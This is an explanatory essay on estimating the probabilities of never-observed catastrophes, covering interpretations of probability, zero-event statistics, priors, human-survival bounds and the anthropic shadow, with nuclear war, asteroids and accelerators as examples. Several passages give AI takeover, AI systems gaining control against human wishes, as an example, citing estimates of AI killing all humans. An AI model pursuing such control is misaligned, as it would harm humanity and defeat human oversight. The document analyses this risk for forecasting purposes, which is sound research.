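# Statistical methods for estimating the probability of unprecedented catastrophes: what they can and cannot contribute

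## What does a probability mean for an event that has never happened?

An unprecedented catastrophe is a very harmful event of a kind that has never been recorded. Human extinction is the most extreme example. Another example is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Insurers and doctors usually estimate probabilities by counting past events, such as fires per thousand houses or deaths per thousand patients. Unprecedented catastrophes can't be counted this way, so researchers use other methods. Some extrapolate from smaller events, some calculate how ordinary failures could combine into a disaster, and many ask experts. The resulting estimates help people decide which dangers to work on first.

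Such numbers for AI led to a public dispute in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The local press soon reported his figure in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). The software engineer Jake Gold objected in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a track record of predicting one. A month later, the mathematician Timothy Gowers explained why he had agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical AI safety without knowing how worried he ought to be. He argued in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians can cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save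 more than eight million lives in expectation. That is 0.001 times a world population of just over eight billion, so the 0.1% has to be a tenth of a percentage point. People mean at least three different things by the probability used in such a calculation.

### Frequency, tendency and belief

One meaning of probability is frequency, such as the share of tosses on which a coin lands heads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains why this definition is a problem for single events. A single toss yields a frequency of either 0 or 1, however fair the coin. An event that has never occurred has a frequency of 0, so every new kind of disaster would have probability zero until it first happened. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, instead defined probability as the frequency in an endless hypothetical series of trials, and he accepted that single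 cases then have no probability. He wrote that the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". By that standard, Hubinger's 10% and any rival estimate are meaningless.

Karl Popper wanted to explain probabilities of single events in quantum physics, such as a particular radium atom's probability of 1/2 of decaying within 1,600 years. He proposed that a probability is a physical tendency, or propensity, of the whole experimental set-up. At first, he still tied this propensity to what the set-up would produce over many repetitions. Ronald Giere later dropped the link to repetitions and allowed a propensity to belong to a single occasion. The world of 2026 may have such a propensity towards an AI takeover, but nobody can run 2026 again to measure it. Critics such as Donald Gillies reject single-case propensities because claims about them are untestable.

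The remaining meaning is degree of belief, or subjective probability, which is a number for how strongly a person believes that something will happen. It applies easily to one-off events. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a review of methods in research on human extinction, reports that this meaning dominates the field. Hubinger's figure is a degree of belief, so it can be meaningful without any past extinctions, which answers half of Gold's complaint. The other half stands because a meaningful belief may still deserve no trust, and the usual reason to trust one is a track record.

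### What coherence demands

Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and Bruno de Finetti after him, used bets to give degrees of belief a precise meaning. A person's probability for an event is the price at which they would as readily buy as sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who believes a statement to degree 0.51 and its denial to degree 0.51. This person will pay $1.02 for two tickets that together return exactly $1, a sure loss of two cents. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability is open to one. Degrees of belief that obey those laws are called coherent, and John Kemeny showed in 1955 that no Dutch book can be made against someone who holds them.

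Nobody could collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, for example, a man in Britain placed a bet that would have paid a million pounds if the world ended. The standard solution is to ask what price a person regards as fair for such a bet, without having them place it.

Coherence requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another. Someone who assigns a probability of 10% to extinction by AI within ten years must assign 90% to its not happening in that time, at least 10% to its happening within fifty years, and at least 10% to extinction from any cause within ten. But someone who starts from one in a million and adjusts the other figures to match is just as coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a coherent person could even be certain that a particular sentence rules the universe.

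So something besides coherence has to narrow the range. Ramsey argued that if a person habitually concludes that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow, the best degree of belief for that person is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. David Lewis added that someone who knows the objective chance of an event should believe in it to that degree. Extinction has neither a proportion nor a known chance to go by, so estimates have to rely on indirect evidence and a prior, the probability distribution that a person holds before seeing the data. In most sciences the data soon outweigh the prior, but Beard and colleagues observe that the choice of prior matters far more when evidence is this sparse.

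### Chance, ignorance and the hazard rate

When a flipped coin has landed but is still covered, the remaining uncertainty is a fact about the observer and not about the coin, as Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* explains. The observer may give a probability of 50% both before the toss and after it, but looking at the coin can settle the question only once it has landed. Estimates of catastrophe mix these two kinds of uncertainty. Whether a radar operator misreads a screen on a given night is close to chance, but whether a certain way of training AI systems reliably makes them accept human control is a fact that nobody yet knows and that research could settle.

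The mixture matters as soon as anyone converts a yearly figure into a figure for a century. The tool for the conversion is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. Suppose the rate is a constant *r* per year and the period is *T* years. Divide the period into *n* short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval is about 1 − *rT*/*n*, and the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *rT*/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−*rT*) as the intervals shrink. The probability of at least one event is therefore

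P = 1 − exp(−*rT*).

At 0.1% a year over a century, *rT* is 0.1 and P is about 9.5%. Adding up the yearly probabilities gives 10%, which is close. At 2% a year, the sum would be an impossible 200%, while the formula gives 86%.

The formula also works backwards, which makes it useful for comparing estimates that cover different periods. A 10% chance within ten years corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.05% a year. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a survey of the subject, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord also gave a one in ten chance of extinction from AI, but over a whole century. That corresponds to about 0.105% a year, a tenth of the first rate.

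All this assumes stationarity, meaning that the process behind the events does not change over time. That assumption is doubtful for a technology that changes every few months. If the rate varies, the sum of the yearly rates replaces *rT*, and each of those rates has to be forecast.

A yearly probability cannot simply go into the formula if the person who gave it is unsure of the rate. For example, an analyst might be sure that the rate is 0.1% a year, while her colleague is 99% confident that the catastrophe cannot happen at all and gives the remaining 1% to a rate of 10% a year. Both would put the probability for next year at roughly 0.1%. For the next century, the analyst would put it at 9.5% and her colleague at 1%, because he thinks the danger is only 1% likely to be real, and if it is real, the catastrophe will almost certainly happen within a hundred years.

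### Three grades of "unprecedented"

Events without a record differ in how much nearby evidence they leave, and three grades are worth keeping apart.

Some events are unprecedented in size, but there is evidence about the same physical process at other scales. No one has recorded the impact of an asteroid ten kilometres across, the size of the one that struck at Chicxulub 66 million years ago. But smaller bodies hit the Earth all the time, and astronomers can track the large ones with telescopes. They have plotted the paths of 95% of the asteroids wider than one kilometre, and ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact by a body of that size in the coming century.

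Some events are unprecedented only in a particular system. A newly designed reactor has never melted down, but its pumps, valves and backup generators have failure records from other plants, and older reactors have melted down. Engineers can combine the parts' records to estimate the probability of a meltdown if they have thought of the ways the parts can fail together. Researchers have treated a pandemic from laboratory-modified influenza in the same way, as a laboratory infection followed by a failure of containment.

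An AI takeover is unprecedented in kind. There are no smaller takeovers to extrapolate from, and there is no agreed list of parts with known failure rates. Using evidence from elsewhere (software failures, coups, the behaviour of today's models in tests) requires an argument that the cases are alike, and people who reject that argument can reasonably set the evidence aside.

The borders between the three grades are not sharp. A nuclear war with thousands of warheads is unprecedented in size if we start from the two bombs of 1945, and unprecedented in system if we start from the warning networks that could set it off by mistake. ÓhÉigeartaigh divides events slightly differently, separating extremely rare events from entirely new developments, for which researchers must rely mostly on expert judgement, and adding scenarios in which several risks interact. Interaction can complicate any of the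 three grades. In his example, a planet recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid.

### Where the published numbers come from

Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about the likelihood of such disasters, covering 13 kinds of hazard. They sorted the methods behind these claims, along with others that researchers could use, into ten groups and rated each method from Very Low to High on four criteria. Rigour is how well the method uses the limited evidence, and uncertainty is how well it handles and reports what nobody knows. Accessibility is whether a small research group could apply it, and utility is whether the results help with policy and communication.

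| Method | What it involves | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasoning from humanity's place in history, without data on particular threats | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Simple formulas fitted to past events | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Combining the failures that could lead to disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
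| Bayesian networks | Fault trees extended to causes that depend on one another | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large-scale models | Climate, epidemic or asteroid models pushed to extremes | High | High | Very Low | High |
| Individual opinion | One person's estimate | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averages or medians over many people | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
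| Weighted aggregation | Surveys that count some respondents more heavily | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation | Training experts, or having them compare reasons and revise | High/Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Prices of bets on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

These grades are informal judgements by three reviewers. The criteria do not include accuracy, which would be hard to assess because there are no outcomes to check an extinction estimate against. Every method scores Low or worse on at least one criterion, and the reviewers concluded that none is best for all purposes.

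They were more troubled by how carelessly people apply the methods and repeat the results. Several publications cite a 2006 working paper for an extinction estimate, although its author never published it and no copy is available online. Researchers on extinction often quote one estimate of the frequency of supervolcanic eruptions that many volcanologists consider too pessimistic. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory-modified influenza, but their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. And 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or analytical argument.

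The review dealt with probability and left severity aside, while warning that its sources did not all mean the same disaster. Some estimated the chance of extinction, some the chance of a collapse of civilisation, and some named no threshold. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) took up this gap in his reply, GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. He split the probability in two:

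P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂,

where P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war, and P₂ is the probability that the harm, once the event has happened, reaches a stated threshold. Baum used the collapse of civilisation as the threshold. With invented figures, a 10% chance of nuclear war and a 5% chance that such a war ends civilisation give 0.5%. Anyone who quotes the 10% as the risk of collapse is out by a factor of twenty. The two factors also call for different research, since P₂ depends largely on how well the survivors cope.

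In their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) welcomed most of this but were concerned about the definitions, because a term like "existential catastrophe" can carry a value judgement as well as a description. Even the plainer term "global catastrophe" has no fixed threshold. ÓhÉigeartaigh lists one definition that starts at ten million deaths and another that starts at a tenth of the world's population, roughly eighty times as many. Definitions are also loose in the debate about AI. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) asked which outcomes could count as similarly bad. Some readers might include a takeover that leaves people alive but powerless, while others might not, so the probability of a takeover is not the same as the probability of extinction.

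Hubinger's figure is more clearly defined than most, since it specifies an outcome, the death of all humans, and a period, ten years. Its condition is less clear. Maxwell gives it as the risk "without proper safeguards", while Gold repeats it with no condition. If safeguards are likely and would work, the unconditional risk could be far lower than the risk without them.

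## What can a record with no occurrences show?

The simplest evidence about a catastrophe that has never happened is the number of years without it. For example, no country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years between the United States' bombing of Nagasaki on 9 August 1945 and the latest anniversary, covered in Euronews' *Nagasaki 81st anniversary sparks debate over nuclear deterrence* (2026).

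The count starts just after a nuclear attack, so the wartime use of nuclear weapons is not strictly unprecedented. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, counted the Second World War as one nuclear war in 72 years, a rate of about 1.4% a year. They distrusted that figure, partly because the United States did not have to fear nuclear retaliation in 1945. Leaving out 1945 gives a record of 81 years with no events.

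### The rule of three

Suppose that every year carries the same unknown probability *p* of wartime use, and that the years are independent, so that the outcome of one has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find how high *p* could be before a clean record becomes a surprise, set that chance to 5%:

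(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three. With *n* = 81 it gives 3.7% a year, and solving the equation exactly gives 3.6%. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) repeated it for surgeons reporting operations with no deaths, and advised using it when there are more than 30 patients.

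The 3.6% is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval that starts at zero. If analysts applied the procedure to many different records, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the yearly risk of nuclear use is below 3.6%, because calculating that probability requires a prior. The 5% is a convention. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) shows that the rule comes from a one-sided limit and that no other popular frequentist method leads to it. Splitting the 5% equally between the two ends of the interval raises the upper limit to 4.5% a year for the same record. The paper also corrects the common misreading that the next sample of the same size will contain at most three events. At 3.6% a year, there would be about three uses on average in the next 81 years, and more than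 three about a third of the time.

The chance of a clean record at different values of *p* shows how much the 81 years can tell us.

| Yearly probability of use | Chance of 81 years without use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 1.6% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

A yearly probability of 10% is very hard to reconcile with the record, but 1% is easily consistent with it. At 1% a year, the chance of at least one use in a century is 63%. The record barely distinguishes 0.1% from 0.01%. Someone who thought these two values equally likely in 1945 should now favour the lower one by odds of only about 1.08 to 1, although the higher one implies roughly ten times the chance of a use in the next century. The upper limit also falls slowly, and would take about 3,000 years without a use to reach 0.1% a year. The same arithmetic makes it impractical to prove by testing alone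 that aircraft software almost never fails.

### Laplace, Jeffreys and the choice of prior

Anyone comparing nuclear war with other dangers needs an estimate as well as a limit. The observed frequency, zero, is no use as an estimate. Physicists have the same problem when a detector registers nothing. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) found no acceptable solution in classical statistics and turned to Bayesian methods. A Bayesian starts with a prior over the possible values of *p*, multiplies it by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and rescales the result to add up to one. The mean of the resulting distribution, called the posterior, is the probability of an event in the next period.

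Pierre-Simon Laplace used a uniform prior, in which every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* periods without an event, the posterior mean is

1/(*n* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. For nuclear use it gives 1/83, or 1.2% for the next year. To look further ahead, multiply the chances of getting through each year in turn. The chance for the first is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If that year is clean, the chance for the second is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. Nearly everything cancels, and the probability of no event in the next *m* periods is

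(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

The chance of no use in the next century is 82/182, or 45%, so the chance of at least one use is 55%. If the rate were known to be 1/83 a year, the chance of at least one use would be 70%, but here the rate is uncertain.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that puts more weight near 0 and near 1. With it, the posterior mean is 0.5/(*n* + 1), so the probability for the next year is 0.5/82, or 0.6%. The chance of at least one use in the next century falls to 33%. Both calculations use the same 81 years, so the whole difference comes from the prior.

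Both priors are meant to express ignorance, but they disagree. The statistician Agresti recounts Ronald Fisher's 1956 objection that a uniform prior on a different scale gives a different result. For example, a person who knows nothing about the yearly probability of nuclear war also knows nothing about the average wait for one, yet treating all probabilities as equally likely puts half the weight on waits shorter than two years. Jeffreys designed his prior to give consistent answers when the scale changes. A third standard prior is uniform on the logarithm of the odds, but with no events in the record, its posterior concentrates at zero and gives no usable estimate.

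Other estimates can be made without stating a prior. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, recommend 2/(5*n*), which approximates the estimate that minimizes the largest expected error. For nuclear use, this gives 0.5% a year. Freeman (2011), in *What To Do When Nothing Has Happened*, collected 13 ways for safety engineers to estimate the frequency of an accident with no recorded occurrences.

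Laplace's rule has another weakness when the record is a stretch of time rather than a series of separate trials, because the answer depends on how the time is divided. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because a uniform prior for each decade is a different belief from a uniform prior for each year. Before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a probability of 1/2, and the second gave it 1/11. Sevilla and Erdil divide time ever more finely, which makes the probability of no event in the next *t* years 1/(1 + *t*/*T*) after *T* years without one. This changes the estimate for nuclear use in the next year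 only from 1/83 to 1/82, but the correction matters more when the record is short compared with the unit of counting.

### Priors with information in them

A uniform prior implies a 50% chance of the event in the first year. As *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out, someone using it in 1950, the first full year in which two countries had nuclear weapons, would have put the probability of nuclear war that year at 50%. The same person would have given the Gherkin, a London office tower, a 50% chance of collapsing in its first year. The post suggests adding a number *M* to the denominator, giving 1/(*n* + *M* + 2), and choosing *M* so that the first-year probability is reasonable. For nuclear war, one could choose *M* by looking at how often the two most powerful countries have gone to all-out war with each other. The table applies this method to the 81 years, with two invented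 starting values alongside the standard priors.

| Prior | First year, before any record | Next year, after 81 clean years | At least one use in the next century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (Laplace) | 50% | 1.2% | 55% |
| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.6% | 33% |
| *M* = 48 | 2% | 0.8% | 43% |
| *M* = 998 | 0.1% | 0.09% | 8% |

In the last row, 81 years without nuclear war have hardly changed the estimate, because someone who already thought nuclear war very unlikely would have expected such a record.

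Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that such informative priors are especially valuable when the count is zero. They use an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which radiologists replace a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The new agent has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the risk of the old agent. No radiologist would have thought a risk that high very plausible before seeing these results. A uniform prior is even stranger, since it puts half its weight on risks above 50%.

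They instead set the prior mean to the old agent's risk, 0.15%, and supposed that an expert was 95% sure the new risk was below 0.75%. They fitted a beta distribution, a family of curves for probabilities with two parameters, *a* and *b*, and a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). After *n* trials without an event, *b* becomes *b* + *n*, so the new mean is *a*/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Matching the two prior figures requires *a* = 0.042 and *b* = 27.96. After 167 cases without an event, the mean is 0.042/195, or 0.022%, with a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

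They also warn that a cautious upper limit on one probability can make a later calculation understate a danger. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about one baby in 250,000. If we take the rule-of-three limit of 3/13,000 as the test's false-positive rate, Casey's chance of having the disorder is just under 2%. Using what medical experts knew about the test, Winkler and his co-authors put the false-positive rate at 1/14,000, which made her chance 5.3%, about three times as high. An analyst who deliberately overstates the rate of false alarms in a missile warning system would likewise understate the chance that a given alarm is real.

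The obvious objection is that the prior now determines the answer. Ristad (1995) makes this objection in *A Natural Law of Succession*, using Laplace's own example of the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Laplace counted 1,826,213 recorded sunrises, which gives a chance of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun will not rise. Ristad notes that this is more than five times the chance of winning a New Jersey lottery. Laplace knew the figure was absurd, and added that anyone who understood the motions of the heavens would be far more confident of the sunrise. Ristad replies that if we have to study astronomy to choose the prior, we may as well ignore the count of sunrises.

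The contrast agent example shows that the objection has force even when the prior looks sensible. The fitted curve puts about two thirds of its weight on risks below one in a million, although the expert never said this. That is why only 167 clean cases cut the estimate to a seventh of its starting value. If the prior had the same mean but carried as much weight as data from 1,000 earlier patients, the estimate after those cases would be 0.13%, six times as high.

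Winkler and colleagues reply that a supposedly neutral prior also determines the answer. When they varied the neutral prior in the contrast-agent example, the upper limit ranged from 1.8% down to almost nothing. The nuclear example supports their point, because its uniform prior implies that 81 years of peace had only a 1 in 82 chance. An analyst who states an informative prior at least lets others dispute it, but its accuracy depends on the evidence behind it. Engineers often have good evidence. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, report that priors built from the failure records of similar equipment often give more accurate results than noninformative ones. No comparable set of cases exists for nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combined history, expert views and forecasts to estimate a probability of about 0.38% a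 year for that narrower event. At that rate, a clean record of 81 years has a 73% chance, so the record is consistent with the estimate but provides little support for it.

One wartime use would change the estimates far more than another year without one. A quiet 82nd year would move Laplace's estimate only from 1/83 to 1/84, while a use in that year would double it to 2.4% and triple Jeffreys's to 1.8%. Cook's *First time seeing a rare event* uses the Jeffreys prior and gives an approximate 95% range of 0.1/*N* to 4.7/*N* when the first event occurs on trial *N*, or about 0.1% to 5.7% here.

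### Independence and stationarity

All these calculations assume that the years are independent and that the underlying probability stays the same. (Extinction breaks the count in another way, since it would leave nobody to record it.)

The years are not independent if they share a cause. Suppose fear of retaliation alone kept the peace throughout. The 81 years would then be closer to one long trial than to 81 separate ones, and one trial without an occurrence rules out only probabilities above 95%. If that fear stopped deterring attacks, every later year would be dangerous.

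The probability also varies from year to year. Baum and colleagues point out that tension makes both deliberate attacks and misread warnings more likely, and that some experts thought the risk of war between NATO and Russia rose during the Ukraine crisis of 2013 to 2015. If all the danger since 1945 had come from ten equally dangerous crises, ten trials without a nuclear attack would give an upper limit of 26% per crisis. Averaged over 81 years, that limit is still only a few per cent a year, but the average is a poor guide to the risk in a year with a crisis.

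A clean record can mislead even more when the hazard rises steadily. If the hazard rate started at 0.013% a year in 1945 and doubled every ten years, the total hazard over the 81 years would be 0.5. The chance of a clean record would be exp(−0.5), or 61%, so such a record would not be surprising. But the next decade would carry about as much hazard as all the earlier ones together, making the chance of nuclear use in the next ten years 39%. A constant rate with the same total hazard over the 81 years would give 6%.

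The upper limit varies just as much. A 5% chance of a clean record corresponds to a total hazard of 3, however it is spread over the years. If it is spread evenly, the limit for the coming year is the familiar 3.6%. If the rate has doubled every decade, the limit is 19%. If the rate has halved every decade, as someone who thinks the early Cold War was the most dangerous time might argue, the limit is 0.07%. We cannot use the clean record to choose between these three histories, because it was equally likely under each.

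## Does humanity's survival so far show that the risk is low?

Humanity has survived for much longer than the 81 years since Nagasaki. Fossils of anatomically modern humans from Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record of survival to put an upper bound on the chance of extinction from all natural causes together. They did this instead of adding up separate estimates for asteroids, supervolcanoes and other hazards, because nobody can be sure that such a list is complete.

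### The survival bound

At a constant hazard rate *r*, the chance of surviving *T* years is exp(−*rT*). At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, *rT* is 2.3 over 200,000 years and exp(−2.3) is 0.10, so only about one species in ten would last as long as ours has. At 1 in 14,000 a year, *rT* is about 14 and the chance of lasting this long is roughly one in a million. Snyder-Beattie et al. conclude that the true rate is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. The rule of three, which finds the rate at which the chance of surviving the whole period is 5%, gives an upper limit of 1 in 67,000.

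Older starting dates give lower limits.

| Start of the record | Length in years | Yearly rate that gives survival a 1 in 10 chance | Yearly rate that gives survival a one in a million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans (Ethiopian fossils) | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans (an older Moroccan fossil) | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

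An annual risk of 1 in 87,000 adds up to about 0.1% over a century. The last row needs more care because the genus survived while several of its species, including *Homo erectus*, died out. Still, other evidence fits even that row's limit fairly well. The median species in the human lineage lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. The highest estimate Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for the median mammal is 1.8 extinctions per million years. The fossil record also contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

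The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined over that time. Our ancestors had no nuclear weapons, engineered viruses or AI systems, so their survival is no evidence about the risk from these.

ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Seth Baum's warning that the bound leaves out ways natural hazards could interact with a fragile modern civilisation. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The bound still gives some information in such cases. Anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease at 1 in 1,000 must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made the danger at least 14 times worse.

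Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors also conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but their evidence is weaker here. They cite John F. Kennedy's judgement that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis were between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand causes extinction, the lower of those odds gives a risk of 1 in 3,000 for 1962, more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit. But 1962 was an exceptional year, and the same risk averaged over the 81 years since Nagasaki is about 1 in 240,000 a year, below the limit of 1 in 87,000.

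### The anthropic shadow

Only survivors can examine a record of survival, which creates a bias that statisticians call an observation selection effect. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that this bias makes people underestimate how often the worst natural disasters happen.

Their example is a supervolcanic eruption with a 50% chance of happening in a million years and a 10% chance of leaving any human survivors. Imagine a thousand planets in this position. Five hundred have no eruption. The other five hundred do, and people survive on fifty of them. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, of which only fifty, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. In general, if the eruption has probability *P* and people survive it with probability *Q*, the share of surviving planets with an eruption in their past is

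*PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*).

As *Q* approaches zero, this share does too, however common the eruptions are. Ćirković and his colleagues concluded that if a kind of disaster always kills everyone, the historical record cannot be trusted to show how likely it is. They called the part of history that survivors cannot observe the anthropic shadow. For example, no one will ever find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, because humans would not exist after such an impact. The same problem affects estimates for supervolcanoes, nearby supernovae and extreme solar flares when they rely on records from Earth. Evidence from elsewhere, such as telescope surveys of asteroids, can reduce the problem.

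Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors checked how much this could weaken their own bound. They assumed that a new human species needs some further development, such as language or science, before it can study its past. If this development happens by chance at a constant rate, the correction is small. Even if it takes extremely long on average, the limit of 1 in 87,000 rises only to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. This is because, when the extinction rate is high, the species that survive long enough to develop science are mostly those that do so early, and their past is short. If species typically died out after 1,000 years and needed a million years on average to develop science, the few that succeeded would typically do so after about 1,000 years, so a record of 200,000 years would still be very unlikely.

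The bound fails only if species always take nearly the same time to develop science. If that time is 200,000 years, every species able to ask about its extinction risk will have survived at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible. At one extinction per 10,000 years, a species has only about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. They argue that anyone who allows for such luck should also allow for a species that develops science unusually early. They add that some African communities were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

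### Is survival itself evidence?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that no correction is needed. He accepts that if eruptions have a 50% chance per period, survivors will typically find them in only 9% of periods. But survivors have to work in the other direction, estimating the chance from what they have found.

A hypothetical survivor thinks the chance of an eruption is equally likely to be 50% or 1 in 11 per period. She finds exactly one eruption in eleven periods, and she knows that humanity had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Humanity's chance of lasting eleven periods was 39% if the chance of an eruption is 1 in 11, but only 0.14% if it is 50%. Survival therefore favours the lower figure by about 281 to 1.

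Among the worlds in which humanity survived, exactly one eruption occurs in 39% if the chance of an eruption is 50%, but in only 10% if it is 1 in 11. This favours the higher figure by 3.9 to 1, and is the "anthropic shadow" that Ćirković and his co-authors describe. Dividing the earlier 281 to 1 by 3.9 leaves odds of about 72 to 1 for the lower figure. One head in eleven coin tosses gives exactly the same odds in favour of a coin that lands heads 1 time in 11 over a fair coin. The shadow is real but cancels out, because once the number of eruptions is known, the chance that humanity survived them all depends only on how deadly they are, not on how often they happen.

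The cancellation works only if survivors may count their own survival as evidence. A defender of the shadow can object that survivors could never have observed anything else. Thomas replies by imagining Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet without eruptions. She could have found the Earth dead, so she can clearly count its survival as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, can know everything she knows about its history. Thomas sees no reason why learning "I am Jack" rather than "I am Jill" should change anyone's estimate of the eruption rate.

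*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that reaches a similar conclusion, uses Russian roulette as an example. You pick one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger and survive, then have to play again with either gun. Players who keep their gun have about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while those who switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance, so surviving the first round is evidence that you picked the safer gun. A commenter defended the anthropic shadow by arguing that people who could not have seen any other outcome should use only the probabilities among survivors, but later withdrew the argument.

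The anthropic shadow can return if there are very many inhabited planets. Some of them will have observers after a million years whatever the eruption rate is, so the existence of such observers is no evidence of a low rate. But this argument works only if people reason as though they were randomly drawn from observers at the same stage of their planets' histories. According to the post, this choice is arbitrary, and drawing from all observers at all times gives a different answer. Thomas thinks that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how many observers exist, though he expects this to be controversial.

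The roulette example makes it hard to ignore survival altogether, at least when the answer will guide a decision. For natural extinction, the dispute makes little practical difference, because Thomas arrives at exactly the original limits, and the correction that Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors consider plausible raises them by less than a factor of two.

### Could a particle accelerator destroy the Earth?

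In 1999, newspapers asked whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which was about to start operating at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, could destroy the planet. Physicists considered three ways this might happen. A collision might create a black hole. It might trigger vacuum decay, in which empty space would drop to a lower-energy state and the change would spread at the speed of light. Or it might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that turns ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

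The main evidence that accelerators were safe was that cosmic rays with at least as much energy as the particles in an accelerator have struck the Moon and other bodies for billions of years, and the Moon has survived. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had first used this argument in 1983, in response to the fear of vacuum decay.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however likely its destruction was. Evidence from the survival of other planets and very old stars largely avoids this bias, because people on Earth could have noticed their destruction. But vacuum decay would arrive without warning and kill anyone it reached, so every living observer sees an undamaged universe.

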